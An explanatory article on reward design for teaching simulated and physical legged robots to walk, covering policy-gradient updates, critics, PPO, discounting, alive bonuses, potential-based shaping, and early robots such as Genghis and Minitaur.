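# Reward design in reinforcement learning: teaching a legged robot to walk

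## How trial and error turns rewards into behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer improves at a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical score called the reward. An engineer writes a reward function, a formula that scores what happens at each moment, and leaves an algorithm to search for behaviour that earns a high total. Reward design means writing that formula so that the behaviour that scores well is the behaviour the engineer wanted.

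Anyone can recognise walking, but no sensor measures it, so an engineer training a legged robot has to define it using things a computer can measure, such as speed, tilt and motor torque. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) describes training entirely in a physics simulator as a widely used way to produce walking controllers, each of which condenses thousands of hours of simulated experience.

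### What happens fifty times a second

The Unitree Go2, the four-legged robot used in *Towards Dynamic Quadrupedal Gaits* (2025), has twelve motors, one for each leg's hip, thigh and calf joints. A robot like this senses its state as a short list of numbers. *Learning Highly Dynamic Skills Transition for Quadruped Jumping Through Constrained Space* (2026) uses 42: three for how fast the body is rotating, three for the direction of gravity relative to the body (which shows how far it is tilting), twelve joint angles, twelve joint speeds, and the twelve commands from the previous moment. The engineers add the velocity they want from the robot to this list.

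The policy is the rule that maps these inputs to twelve outputs, one per motor. It is usually a small neural network. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) uses three hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, which gives a twelve-motor robot's policy roughly 190,000 adjustable numbers, called parameters. Learning changes only these parameters.

The outputs are normally target angles for the joints, and a simple controller turns each target into torque. On the Go2, it multiplies the gap between target and actual angle by 30 and subtracts 0.65 times the joint's speed, so a motionless joint 0.1 radian short of its target gets 3 newton-metres. According to Frey and colleagues, using target angles instead of raw torques makes exploration easier during training. This is probably because random target angles near a standing pose make the robot move only slightly,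 while random torques mostly make it collapse.

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) ran this cycle 50 times per second of simulated time. At each step, the policy read its inputs and issued twelve targets, the simulator advanced the robot's motion by 0.02 seconds, and the reward function scored the result. Each attempt, called an episode, lasted at most 20 seconds, or 1,000 steps. If the robot's body hit the ground, the episode ended and the robot started again.

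One reward covers only a fiftieth of a second. What the algorithm tries to raise is the return, the sum of the rewards over the attempt, with later ones counted for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ at the next, and so on, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number just below 1. Rudin and colleagues set it at 0.99. The discount compounds 50 times a second, so a reward one second away counts for 61 per cent of its full value, and one five seconds away for 8 per cent. A robot that collected a reward of 1 at every step for ever would have a return of only 100.

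The discount therefore affects which behaviour scores highest. Suppose the only reward is 10 points for reaching a target. At the start, those points are worth about 3.7 if the robot takes two seconds to arrive and 1.3 if it takes four, so arriving sooner scores higher even though the reward formula has no term for speed. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, treat the discount mainly as a way to reduce noise, because rewards in the distant future depend on so many other actions that including them makes it harder to estimate the effect of any one action. The drawback is a bias against actions whose rewards come late.

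### One update, worked through

At the start of training, the network's parameters are random and the robot collapses. It has no example of a better movement to copy, so improvement has to come from variation. For each motor, the network outputs the centre of a bell curve, and the computer draws the actual command at random from that curve. The same policy in the same posture therefore bends a knee slightly more on one attempt than on another. This variation is called exploration. Without it, every attempt from the same start in the same simulator would be identical, so there would be nothing to compare.

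Nearly all these robots learn through policy-gradient methods, which run a batch of attempts, compare their returns, and adjust the parameters to make the actions from better attempts more probable. If three attempts have returns of 4, 1 and −2, the average return is 1. Each attempt's advantage is its return minus that average, so the advantages are +3, 0 and −3.

For one command in those attempts, the policy's centre for the left front knee might be 0.20 radians, with a standard deviation (the width of the bell curve) of 0.10. Each attempt's push on the centre equals the attempt's advantage times the distance of the actual command from the centre, divided by the square of the standard deviation.

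| Attempt | Knee command (radians) | Return | Advantage | Push on the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 4 | +3 | +15 |
| Second | 0.22 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0.14 | −2 | −3 | +18 |

The average push is +11. With a step size of 0.001, the centre moves from 0.20 to 0.211, so the knee will bend slightly more on average in the next batch. The good attempt pulled the centre up towards its own value, and the bad attempt pushed it up, away from its own lower value. The average attempt had no effect.

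The algorithm averages A × ∇ log π(a | s) over all the steps it has collected. A is the advantage, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to change the policy's parameters to make that action more probable. A positive advantage moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative one moves them in the opposite direction. The policy uses the same parameters in every situation, so a change to how it moves the knee in one posture also carries over to similar postures.

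Much of any single update is due to luck. The other eleven motors also varied at every step, so the knee may have had nothing to do with why the first attempt went better. Such coincidences cancel out only over many attempts, which is why real training runs use tens of thousands of steps for each update.

Because the advantage is an attempt's return minus the average, the update reinforces any attempt that scores above average, even if its return is negative. If the average return is −5, an attempt that scores −1 has an advantage of +4, and the update makes its actions more likely. If the average is 9, an attempt that scores 4 has an advantage of −5, and the update makes its actions less likely. Adding 100 to all three returns in the example would leave the advantages at +3, 0 and −3. A robot can therefore learn to walk on rewards that are never above zero, although the sign matters when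 the robot's behaviour can change how long an episode lasts.

When every attempt in a batch earns the same return, the parameters do not change. This can happen when the reward is sparse, meaning that the robot gets a point only on reaching a distant goal. If no attempt gets there, all the returns are 0, and so are the advantages. Learning can also stall at a local optimum, a behaviour that every small change makes worse although a very different behaviour would score higher. A robot that shuffles along may lose points whenever it lifts a foot slightly more. A proper trot might earn twice as much, but the update uses only the attempts the robot has made, so it cannot take that higher return into account if no attempt comes near a trot.

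### Credit for a fall

The example gave each attempt a single number, but a full 20-second episode contains 12,000 motor commands, and most of them were probably fine even if the episode ends badly. In a fall, the penalty arrives when the body hits the floor, but by then the commands hardly matter. The mistake may have been a foot that came down too far inward 0.4 seconds earlier. If the algorithm scored each action only by the reward at its own step, it would discourage the harmless last commands and leave the bad foot placement as likely as before. Schulman and colleagues call this delay between an action and its effect on the reward by the field's usual name, the credit assignment problem.

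A partial remedy is to judge each action only by the discounted rewards that come after it, since it cannot have influenced earlier ones. At 50 time steps a second, a foothold 0.4 seconds before a fall is 20 time steps back. With a discount factor of 0.99 per time step, a fall penalty of 10 points still counts for about 8.2 against that foothold. But it counts for even more against the actions in the 19 time steps in between, which may have been a sensible attempt at recovery.

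The critic, a second network trained alongside the policy, addresses this by predicting the return the robot can expect from its present situation if it carries on as it currently does. The algorithm can then score an action by how much it changed the expected return. It adds the reward at this step to γ times the prediction for the next situation, then subtracts the prediction for the present one. Suppose the critic predicts 50 during steady walking and 30 just after the misplaced foot, and the step itself earned 0.5. The score is 0.5 + 0.99 × 30 − 50 = −19.8. The misplaced foot is therefore penalised well before the robot hits the ground. By the time it does, the critic's prediction is already very low, so the impact changes it only slightly. In practice, this prediction replaces the plain average over attempts as the baseline, because it fits the situation the robot was in.

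This depends on the critic being roughly right, which it is not early in training. To handle this, Schulman and colleagues use an estimate that adds up how much the expected total reward rises or falls at each of the following steps, giving each step less weight than the one before. A single setting moves the estimate between relying fully on the critic and relying fully on the rewards that actually followed. Relying on the critic gives a steadier estimate but carries over the critic's errors, while relying on the rewards avoids those errors but adds noise. The estimate needs a run of consecutive steps, and learning suffered when Rudin and colleagues used fewer than 25 steps (half a second of simulated time) per robot.

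The way an episode ends also matters to the critic. A fall cuts off the rewards that would have followed, whereas the 20-second limit exists only for the convenience of training, and the critic cannot predict it because the clock is not among its inputs. Rudin and colleagues therefore treat a time-out as if the walk had continued, by adding the critic's own prediction of the missing rewards. Many implementations had skipped this step. Including it raised the total reward by about 10 to 20 per cent on both flat and rough ground, which shows that the score depends on more than the written formula.

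### Keeping each step small

Updates can also be too large. A batch of simulated experience records what the old policy did. After a few large adjustments to the parameters, the new policy moves differently, and the old comparisons no longer apply to it. This limits how many times the same batch can be reused to save simulation time.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the usual method for discouraging large policy changes on a single batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, track the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. The ratio starts at 1. For an action with an advantage of +3, the objective rises with the ratio until it reaches 3.6 at a ratio of 1.2, then stays flat, so making the action still more probable brings no further gain on that batch. For an action with an advantage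 of −3, the gain from making it less probable stops at a ratio of 0.8. If an adjustment has moved a ratio the wrong way, for example by making a bad action more probable, the limit does not apply and the algorithm can make the full correction. After several passes over the batch, the algorithm discards it and collects a new one with the updated policy. A training run may repeat this cycle more than a thousand times.

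Schulman and colleagues tested the limit on seven simulated control tasks, with three runs on each, and scaled the scores so that random behaviour got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with the limit set at 0.2 either side of 1. Without a limit it was −0.39, worse than random behaviour, although it was negative only because of a very low score on one task. These were small problems and the comparison is nearly a decade old, but later practice supports the result. Schwarke, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in their paper on the robot-learning software library *RSL-RL*, call PPO a standard in the field for its robustness and simplicity.

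What the robot learns still depends on what it happens to try. PPO changes its behaviour in small steps, each scoring slightly better on the written reward than the last, and the final behaviour depends partly on the initial one.

### The reward stays behind

The robot normally does not receive its reward as an input while it walks. Rudin and colleagues give their policy inputs such as velocities, joint positions, earlier commands and the shape of the ground, but no reward. The training software computes the reward and uses it to change the policy's parameters. It can compute the reward from quantities the real robot cannot measure. In *Learning Highly Dynamic Skills Transition for Quadruped Jumping Through Constrained Space*, for instance, the critic receives the body's true forward speed but the policy does not, because the physical robot cannot sense it directly.

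When training ends, the engineers copy only the policy to the robot, not the critic or the reward function. They usually also switch off the random variation, so each motor gets the centre of its bell curve. Rudin and colleagues write, "On the physical robot, our policy is fixed." In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, Vamplew and Foale (2026) give the general rule that, with an ordinary single-number reward, a policy no longer needs rewards once it has stopped learning, provided the environment does not change.

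Their paper is about an exception. Suppose a robot has two separate scores, and only the lower one at the end counts. The robot receives 4 points on one of the scores at random, then must choose which score to add another 4 to. It should choose the one still at zero, but a policy without access to the scores will get this wrong half the time, averaging 2 where 4 was possible. A policy for this kind of task needs the running scores as an input even after deployment. The walking robots here add their reward terms into one number, so the exception does not apply to them.

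*Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, goes further and argues that reward is best understood as something that builds habits into a network during training, and that the trained system will not come to value reward for its own sake. The first claim fairly describes the update worked through above. The second is a prediction about learning systems in general, and a walking policy that doesn't receive reward as an input is too simple to test it.

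If training stops before deployment, a robot that slips on a wet floor learns nothing from the slip. Engineers have to change the reward or the simulator and train the robot again, or let it keep learning after deployment, which requires sensors that can measure the reward.

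## A robot crossing a room under four different rewards

A small change to a reward function can reverse which behaviour scores best. This section uses a constructed example, with numbers simple enough to check by hand. A legged robot starts at one wall of a room and should walk to the opposite wall, 5 metres away. The episode ends when the robot arrives, when it falls, or after 20 seconds. Four behaviours are possible:

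- standing still for the full 20 seconds
- walking at 0.5 metres per second and arriving after 10 seconds
- lunging 1 metre forward in 1 second and falling
- crawling (a very slow walk) at 0.25 metres per second and arriving just as time runs out

The table gives the return for each behaviour under four reward functions, without discounting.

| Reward | Stand | Walk | Lunge and fall | Crawl | Best |
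|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 per metre | 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 | Walk and crawl tie |
| +10 at the wall, −1 per second | −20 | 0 | −1 | −10 | Walk |
| +1 per metre, +1 per second without a fall | 20 | 15 | 2 | 25 | Crawl |
| +1 per metre, −0.1 per second, −10 for a fall | −2 | 4 | −9.1 | 3 | Walk |

An engineer could reasonably write any of these as a first attempt, but only two of them put walking clearly first.

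A reward of 1 point per metre gives walking and crawling the same total, because both cover 5 metres and the formula has no term for time. Discounting later rewards makes walking score higher. If rewards lose 5 per cent of their value with each second of delay, walking is worth about 4.0 and crawling about 3.2. Real training often discounts more steeply. At the rate that Rudin and colleagues used, rewards keep only about 61 per cent of their value with each second of delay, so walking is worth 0.99, the lunge 0.79 and crawling 0.50. The lunge scores higher than crawling safely across the room, even though the robot falls over after one metre, because it earns that metre's reward straight away.

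### When falling scores best

With 10 points for reaching the wall and a penalty of 1 point per second, walking scores one point more than falling. If the engineer adds a penalty of 0.2 points per second of movement to save energy, walking drops to −2, crawling to −14 and lunging into a fall to −1.2, so the fall scores best of the four behaviors. Any movement penalty above about 0.11 points per second makes falling score higher than walking, because the walking robot is penalized for ten seconds, while the lunging robot is penalized for only one before its fall ends the episode.

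*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) demonstrates the same trap with a pendulum that a controller has to keep upright. Its authors plotted how the total score varied with the controller's settings. When they scored the pendulum only with costs and ended the episode once it tipped more than 2 radians from upright, a false optimum appeared, because the controller could stop the costs by pushing the pendulum past the limit. An alive bonus, a fixed reward for every time step before a failure, removed the false optimum. The authors also recommend a penalty for ending the episode early.

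Ending episodes on failure is still useful. Without it, the pendulum had another false optimum, hanging straight down. Ending the episode there stopped the controller from collecting reward for hanging. In a simulated humanoid, ending the episode when anything but the feet touched the ground also removed local optima. The paper therefore suggests keeping early termination and using rewards that never go below zero, so that ending an episode early can never improve the score. In the pendulum test, however, the optimiser made slower progress with such rewards than with costs. Rudin and colleagues get the same protection for the four-legged ANYmal by setting any negative total reward to zero.

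Another remedy is to penalise the fall itself. In the room with the movement penalty, any fall penalty above 0.8 points makes walking the highest-scoring behaviour again. A very large fall penalty, however, can stop an untrained robot from learning to walk at all. The last reward in the table subtracts 10 points for a fall. Suppose every attempt to walk ends either in a full crossing, which scores 4, or in an early fall, which scores −9.1. Standing still scores −2, so trying to walk is better on average only if the robot gets across on more than 54 per cent of its attempts. An untrained robot almost never gets across, so the updates would push it towards standing still, even though walking has the highest return. With a fall penalty of 2, an early fall scores −1.1 and a full crossing still scores 4, so both are better than standing still.

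### When staying upright scores best

An alive bonus removes the incentive to fall but can also remove the incentive to arrive. In the room, with a bonus of 1 point per second, standing still earns 20 points and walking earns only 15, because the robot loses ten seconds of bonus by arriving early. Crawling earns 25, which is the full bonus plus the points for all five metres.

The optimiser can also find behaviours outside the four in the table. A robot that walked to within a centimetre of the wall and waited there would also earn almost 25. With discounting, it would earn more than the crawling robot because it covers the distance sooner. Lowering the bonus solves only part of the problem. Below 0.5 points per second, walking earns more than standing, but without discounting, crawling earns more than walking at any positive bonus.

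Standing still has been a problem in simulated walking tasks. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) notes that in one standard benchmark, a humanoid that stood still for 1,000 time steps collected a bonus of 5,000 points, minus a small penalty for the effort of staying up. The paper's method randomly changes a policy's parameters and moves towards the changes that score well. With the bonus, it found policies that stood still for all 1,000 steps, so the researchers subtracted the bonus during training.

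Removing the bonus does not always help. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained a simulated two-legged walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, then compared the results without counting the bonus. A bonus of 1 clearly did best. With no bonus, the walker rarely learned a basic gait and ended up falling forward. With a bonus of 5, it balanced but never took a step.

The two papers used different learning algorithms, which may explain why one did better without the bonus and the other needed it. The right bonus size therefore can't be worked out from the task alone. It also depends on how the policy controls the motors. Reda and colleagues found that policies that output target angles, as most policies for walking robots do, got stuck standing still more easily than policies that output torques. One fixed set of target angles is enough to hold a standing pose, and the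 bonus rewards the robot for holding it. They solved this by starting training from a wide range of poses and returning to the normal starting pose once the walker had a basic gait. Engineers can also tie the bonus to the other reward terms, as in a gait experiment on the four-legged Unitree A1, where the bonus is just large enough to cancel the penalty for standing still.

### What a constant does to the ranking

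The robot falls on purpose under one reward and avoids arriving under another for the same reason. Adding a constant c to the reward for every second adds c × T to the return, where T is the length of the episode in seconds. If every episode has the same length, all returns change by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. If the robot's behaviour affects when the episode ends, a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short episodes.

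Take the simplest reward, 1 point per metre, and add different constants to it:

| Added per second | Stand | Walk | Lunge and fall | Crawl | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 20 | 15 | 2 | 25 | Crawl |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 | Walk and crawl tie |
| −0.1 | −2 | 4 | 0.9 | 3 | Walk |
| −1 | −20 | −5 | 0 | −15 | Lunge and fall |

Walking returns 5 + 10c, crawling 5 + 20c and the lunge 1 + c. Walking beats crawling only if c is negative, and beats the lunge only if c is above −0.44. The engineer therefore has to choose a time cost between 0 and 0.44 points per second, but the task description doesn't indicate that range. The cost of 0.1 in the first table is within it, so walking would have won there even without the 10-point fall penalty.

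Once an episode ends, the robot in effect receives zero reward forever. Adding a constant to the reward for each step can therefore change whether carrying on is better or worse than ending the episode. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes this problem in scoring functions that a computer infers from people's preferences between examples of behaviour. Adding a constant to such a function does not change how well it fits the preferences, so the preferences alone do not determine whether ending an episode is good or bad.

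Giving every episode the same length avoids the problem. The engineer could run each episode for the full 20 seconds whatever happens, subtracting 1 point per second throughout. With 10 points for reaching the wall and the movement penalty of 0.2, a robot that lunged and fell would keep losing points on the floor until the end and finish at −20.2. The walking robot would finish at −12 and the crawling robot at −14, so walking would again score highest. The drawback is that much of the simulation time goes to robots lying on the floor, especially early in training.

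### Why a distant goal gives a beginner nothing to learn from

Suppose the engineer drops all the penalties and gives only the 10 points for reaching the wall. This sparse reward accurately describes the task, which is to get to the other side. But an untrained robot has to reach the wall by chance before it can learn anything. If the crossing takes ten footsteps and the robot gets each one right one time in ten, it will reach the wall about once in ten billion attempts. Until then, all attempts score the same, so the policy does not change.

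Adding the penalty of 1 point per second makes walking even harder to learn. As long as the robot never reaches the wall, its return is minus the number of seconds the episode lasted. The attempts that end soonest therefore have above-average returns, and the updates train the robot to fall sooner. Walking has the highest return of the four behaviours under this reward, but the updates would push an untrained robot away from it.

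A dense reward gives the robot points throughout the attempt. At 1 point per metre, a robot that falls after 0.3 metres scores higher than one that falls after 0.1 metres, so the algorithm can learn from comparing two failures.

*Deriving Rewards for Reinforcement Learning from Symbolic Behaviour Descriptions of Bipedal Walking* (Harnack, Lüth and colleagues, 2023) measured the difference on a compass walker, a simulated robot with two straight, kneeless legs and motors at the hip and ankle. The sparse reward gave points for the distance covered, but only at the end of a 10-second episode. A fall subtracted 10 points and ended the episode, and jerky control carried a small penalty. A denser version also added 0.01 points at every time step in which the hip moved forward and subtracted 0.01 at every step in which it did not. The researchers trained the walker 15 times on each version with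 PPO, for 500,000 time steps per run.

With the forward reward, the walker came close to its best score after about 200,000 steps. With the sparse reward, it took longer and settled at much shorter distances. The forward version also walked further than the conventional controller the researchers used for comparison, but the sparse version did not.

The robot with the sparse reward did learn to walk, but it had two advantages over one that gets 10 points for reaching the wall and nothing otherwise. It earned more for going further, and it began every episode with its legs already swinging. The experiment therefore probably understates how much a truly sparse reward would hinder a robot that is just starting to learn.

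Harnack and colleagues also tried rewarding the order of the leg movements. They divided a stride into four phases, according to which side of vertical each leg was on and which way it was swinging, and rewarded the walker for going through them in order. This gave the most repeatable results, with a standard deviation in walking distance across runs of 0.74, against 1.30 for the sparse reward. Combining the forward and phase rewards at half strength gave the longest walks. A stable stride always satisfies both, so the combination helped mainly while the walker was still learning a good stride.

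Dense rewards are still normal in work on four-legged robots. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), for example, says that progress in training these robots depends on reward shaping, terrain choice and simulator stability, among other things.

### Rewarding progress without rewarding pacing

Reward shaping means adding terms that guide learning before the robot has reached the goal. These terms can create new ways to score. Suppose the time limit is 40 seconds, and the engineer gives 1 point for every metre forward but subtracts nothing for metres backward. A robot that paces back and forth at 0.5 metres per second covers 20 metres, half of them forward, and earns 10 points, compared with 5 for crossing the room.

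Klassen (2016) recounts in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the bicycle for driving towards the goal and did not penalise it for driving away. It learned to ride around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

The solution is to charge as much for a metre backward as a metre forward pays. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in the paper that Klassen's slides explain, turned this into a general method called potential-based shaping. The engineer chooses a function Φ (phi), called the potential, that gives a number to every situation the robot can be in. In the room, the potential could be the distance from the starting wall in metres. At every step, the training software adds this to the ordinary reward:

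F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the situation before the step, s′ is the situation after it, and γ is the same discount factor as in the return. Without discounting, moving from 2 metres to 2.5 metres earns 0.5 points and moving back loses 0.5, so pacing back and forth earns nothing overall.

With discounting, the extra rewards over three steps add up to:

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

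The +γΦ₁ in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ₁ from the second, and the γ²Φ₂ terms cancel in the same way. However long the episode, this telescoping sum leaves only the starting potential, Φ₀, and the discounted potential at the end. Φ₀ is the same whatever the robot does next, so if the potential at the end is zero, shaping lowers the return of every behaviour from that start by exactly Φ₀ and their ranking stays the same.

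Ng and colleagues used this to prove that a policy is optimal with the shaping reward if and only if it is optimal without it. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal. The theorem's converse is that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some environments. An engineer who uses one therefore needs to know more about the task to be sure that the best policy won't change.

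The guarantee depends on the potential being zero wherever an episode ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two exits. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the first exit is worth 100 + 10γ and the second 1,000γ, where γ is the discount factor, so the algorithm learns to take the second exit whenever γ is above about 0.1. If both potentials are set to zero, it learns to take the first.

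In the room, the robot therefore loses its shaping rewards at the end. A robot that lunges 1 metre earns 1 point for progress, then loses it when it falls because the potential drops to zero. A robot that crosses the room earns 5 points along the way and loses 5 on arrival. So shaping cannot repair a bad reward. With 10 points for reaching the wall, a penalty of 1 point per second and the movement penalty of 0.2, falling is still worth −1.2 and walking −2, whatever potential the engineer chooses.

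### Why shaping can help even though the total stays the same

Shaping can help even if the robot later loses all the shaping reward it gained, because it changes when the robot receives its rewards. Early in training the critic's predictions are poor, and shaping rewards immediately give the algorithm information that the critic would otherwise take a long time to learn.

The best possible potential is the return that an ideal robot could still earn from each position. Under the reward of 10 points at the wall and −1 per second, if the robot's fastest safe speed is 0.5 metres per second, it needs another 10 − 2x seconds from x metres into the room, so it can still earn 10 − (10 − 2x) = 2x points. If the engineer uses 2x as the potential, each second of walking scores −1 + 1 = 0, each second of crawling −0.5, and each second of standing −1. The algorithm can now rank these three after one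 second, although the returns for the whole episode are still 0, −10 and −20. The lunge gets a misleading score of +1 in its only second, then loses 2 points at the fall.

An engineer rarely knows the ideal return in advance, because knowing it would mean having nearly solved the task, so in practice the potential is a guess. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for algorithms that store a predicted return for each action in each situation, adding potential-based shaping leads to the same updates as starting with predictions based on the potential. A good guess therefore gives the algorithm a head start, but the algorithm has to unlearn a bad one. A University of Queensland textbook warns that this kind of shaping may shorten or lengthen training.

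### A test on a humanoid

The theorem concerns the best possible policy, which a real training run may never find. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, tested whether potential-based shaping helps in practice. They trained a simulated MIT Humanoid, a two-legged robot, to run at commanded speeds, with its arms fixed in place and the policy controlling ten leg joints.

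All versions shared a baseline reward that gave points for matching the commanded speed and turning rate, penalized high torques and jerky commands, and subtracted 100 points for failures such as tipping too far. Two versions added terms for keeping the body upright, keeping it 0.6 metres above the ground, and keeping the legs symmetrical and pointing forward. In the direct version, the robot earned these points at every step it held a good posture. In the potential-based version, it earned points only when its posture improved and lost them when it got worse. The researchers trained each version ten times and compared them on the baseline reward alone.

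All three versions reached similar scores within 1,000 updates. The potential-based version learned slightly faster and scored slightly higher, but Jeon and colleagues describe the gain as marginal. That version's results also varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct shaping and 2.03 for the baseline alone. Without shaping, the robot ran with its legs turned inward and often failed in fast turns. Both kinds of shaping corrected this.

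The clearest difference was that potential-based shaping was far less sensitive to the weights of the shaping terms, which the researchers varied from a tenth to ten times their tuned values. With large direct weights, the robot prioritised its posture over running well. The reward for staying upright harmed running the most, because a running body naturally leans and sways. Even at the tuned weights, direct shaping held the body at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the target, while the potential-based version ran at 0.639 metres. An engineer who uses direct shaping therefore has to get the target height right, because the robot will stick to it even if another height would suit running better.

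The researchers also had to depart from the theorem to make training stable. They used a discount factor of 0.99 for the return but set γ to 1 in the shaping formula, because a γ of 0.99 can penalize small improvements. If a robot improves its posture from a potential of 0.800 to 0.805, the formula with γ = 0.99 gives 0.99 × 0.805 − 0.800, or about −0.003. With γ = 1, it gives 0.005.

Because of the mismatch, the sum no longer telescopes completely. It leaves roughly a direct reward of one hundredth of the potential at each step. The shaping can therefore still influence which policy is best, but only weakly, which fits the finding that its weights mattered so little.

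The experiment used one simulated robot whose baseline reward was already dense, so it provides little evidence of how much potential-based shaping would help a robot that gets points only on reaching a distant wall, where guidance is needed most. Jeon and colleagues recommend the potential-based form wherever possible, mainly because it is easier to tune. Direct terms are still used, however. *FT-WBC* (2026), which trains a legged robot that also handles objects, penalizes the robot at every step for how fast its body is rolling and pitching, even if the motion is already slowing.

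## Learning on the physical robot: Genghis and its successors

The scores in the room example depend on knowing how far the robot has walked and whether it has fallen. A simulator can provide this information because it calculates the robot's position at every step. On a physical robot, a reward of 1 point per metre requires a sensor to measure distance, and any error in the measurement becomes an error in the reward. Someone or something also has to put the robot back on its feet after every fall.

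### Genghis

Genghis was a six-legged robot. In *Learning to Coordinate Behaviors*, Maes and Brooks (1990) used it to test an algorithm that learned to coordinate the legs from two kinds of feedback. A trailing wheel turned when the robot moved forward, which counted as positive feedback. Two touch sensors on the belly gave negative feedback when the body hit the ground.

Genghis had no single policy for the whole body. Its software consisted of separate small programs called behaviours, such as one for swinging a particular leg forward, and each behaviour learned independently when to act. It first had to find out whether acting was any use. From a record of when feedback arrived and when the behaviour was active, it computed its relevance:

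relevance = corr(positive, active) − corr(negative, active)

Here corr is the correlation between two yes-or-no events. It is 1 if they always occur together, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if each occurs only when the other does not.

Suppose a behaviour for swinging a leg forward is active at 40 of 100 moments. The wheel registers movement at 32 of those 40 moments and at 18 of the other 60, which gives a correlation of 0.49. If the belly touches the ground a fifth of the time whether or not the leg is swinging, the correlation between belly contact and the behaviour is 0, and the relevance is 0.49.

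A relevant behaviour can still act at the wrong time. Lifting a front leg is safe while the neighbouring legs are on the ground, but can drop the belly onto the floor when they are in the air. Each behaviour therefore also searched for the conditions that made it reliable, meaning that acting was likely to bring positive feedback and unlikely to bring negative feedback. If lifting the leg led to belly contact only when a certain other leg was up, the behaviour could learn to act only when that other leg was down.

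After about 10 minutes, Genghis walked with a tripod gait, in which the front and rear legs on one side swing forward together with the middle leg on the other side while the remaining three legs support the body. When the behaviours searched possible conditions in a planned order, the same gait emerged in 1 minute 45 seconds. The feedback did not specify a tripod. A robot that has to stay balanced at every moment needs at least three feet on the ground, and a tripod gait lets it move the other three at once.

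Genghis could learn this fast partly because it could already swing its legs and only had to learn when to do so. A bad leg lift also brings the robot's belly down almost immediately, so the algorithm could count which events occurred together, without needing a discounted return or a critic.

### Why avoiding falls was enough at first

The positive feedback hardly mattered in this first experiment, because the engineers had in effect built the goal of moving forward into the leg movements Genghis could choose from. All of these movements carried it forward as long as it stayed up, so it learned to walk by learning not to fall on its belly.

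Maes and Brooks then ran a second experiment, in simulation, which added behaviours for swinging a leg backward. These swings did not make the robot fall, but they did not help it walk either. Negative feedback alone cannot remove such movements. If the belly touches the ground equally often with and without them, their correlation with negative feedback is 0, as it was for the forward swing in the example above.

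The wheel's readings distinguish forward swings from backward ones. Suppose that a backward swing is also active at 40 out of 100 moments, but the wheel registers movement at only 8 of those and at 42 of the other 60. Its relevance is −0.49, compared with 0.49 for the forward swing. With positive feedback included, the backward swings gradually disappeared.

The room example has the same gap if the engineer only subtracts points for falling, because a robot that stands still then scores as well as one that walks. How much a reward has to specify depends on what else the robot can do.

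### Four legs instead of six

In his master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, *Learning to Coordinate Behaviours on a Four-Legged Robot*, Taylor (1993) tried the algorithm on a robot with four legs instead of six. He built both a physical robot and a simulation of it, but ran out of time before testing the algorithm on the physical one.

The simulated robot never learned to coordinate its legs well enough to avoid all falls. Some of Taylor's changes to the algorithm helped a lot, and in the best cases the robot fell only occasionally. When he added random errors to the leg movements to make the simulation more realistic, performance got worse, sometimes drastically.

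The geometry of four legs probably explains part of this. When Genghis lifts three legs, the other three form a triangle around the middle of its body. When a four-legged robot lifts one leg, the other three also form a triangle, but one edge runs diagonally under the middle of the body. Unless the robot shifts its weight first, it is on the verge of tipping towards the lifted leg, and a small error in the position of a foot can make it fall. Whether it can safely lift a leg therefore depends on exactly where its weight is, not just on which other legs are up.

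### Minitaur: two hours in a laboratory

According to *A Walk in the Park* (Smith, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022), much of the early work on physical robots that followed used learning to tune a few settings of a movement that engineers had already designed. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues instead trained a neural network from random parameters on Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with eight motors. To their knowledge, nobody had done this on a physical four-legged robot before without first training in simulation.

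They used an algorithm called soft actor-critic. Unlike PPO, it stores past steps and continues to learn from them, which matters when every step takes time on a real machine. It also adds a bonus for varied actions, so that the policy does not settle on one way of moving too early.

The reward at each step had four terms:

r = 1.0 × (xₜ − xₜ₋₁) − 0.05 × |ä| − 0.5 × |φ| − 1.0 × Σ max(−0.3 − qᵢ, 0)

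The first term is the distance the robot moved forward since the previous step. The second penalises jerky movement, measured by the joint acceleration ä. The third penalises leaning to one side, measured by the roll angle φ. The last penalises each front leg whose angle qᵢ goes below −0.3 radians, which means the leg has folded under the body. Haarnoja and colleagues found the last two terms necessary because leaning over and folding the front legs were common ways to fail.

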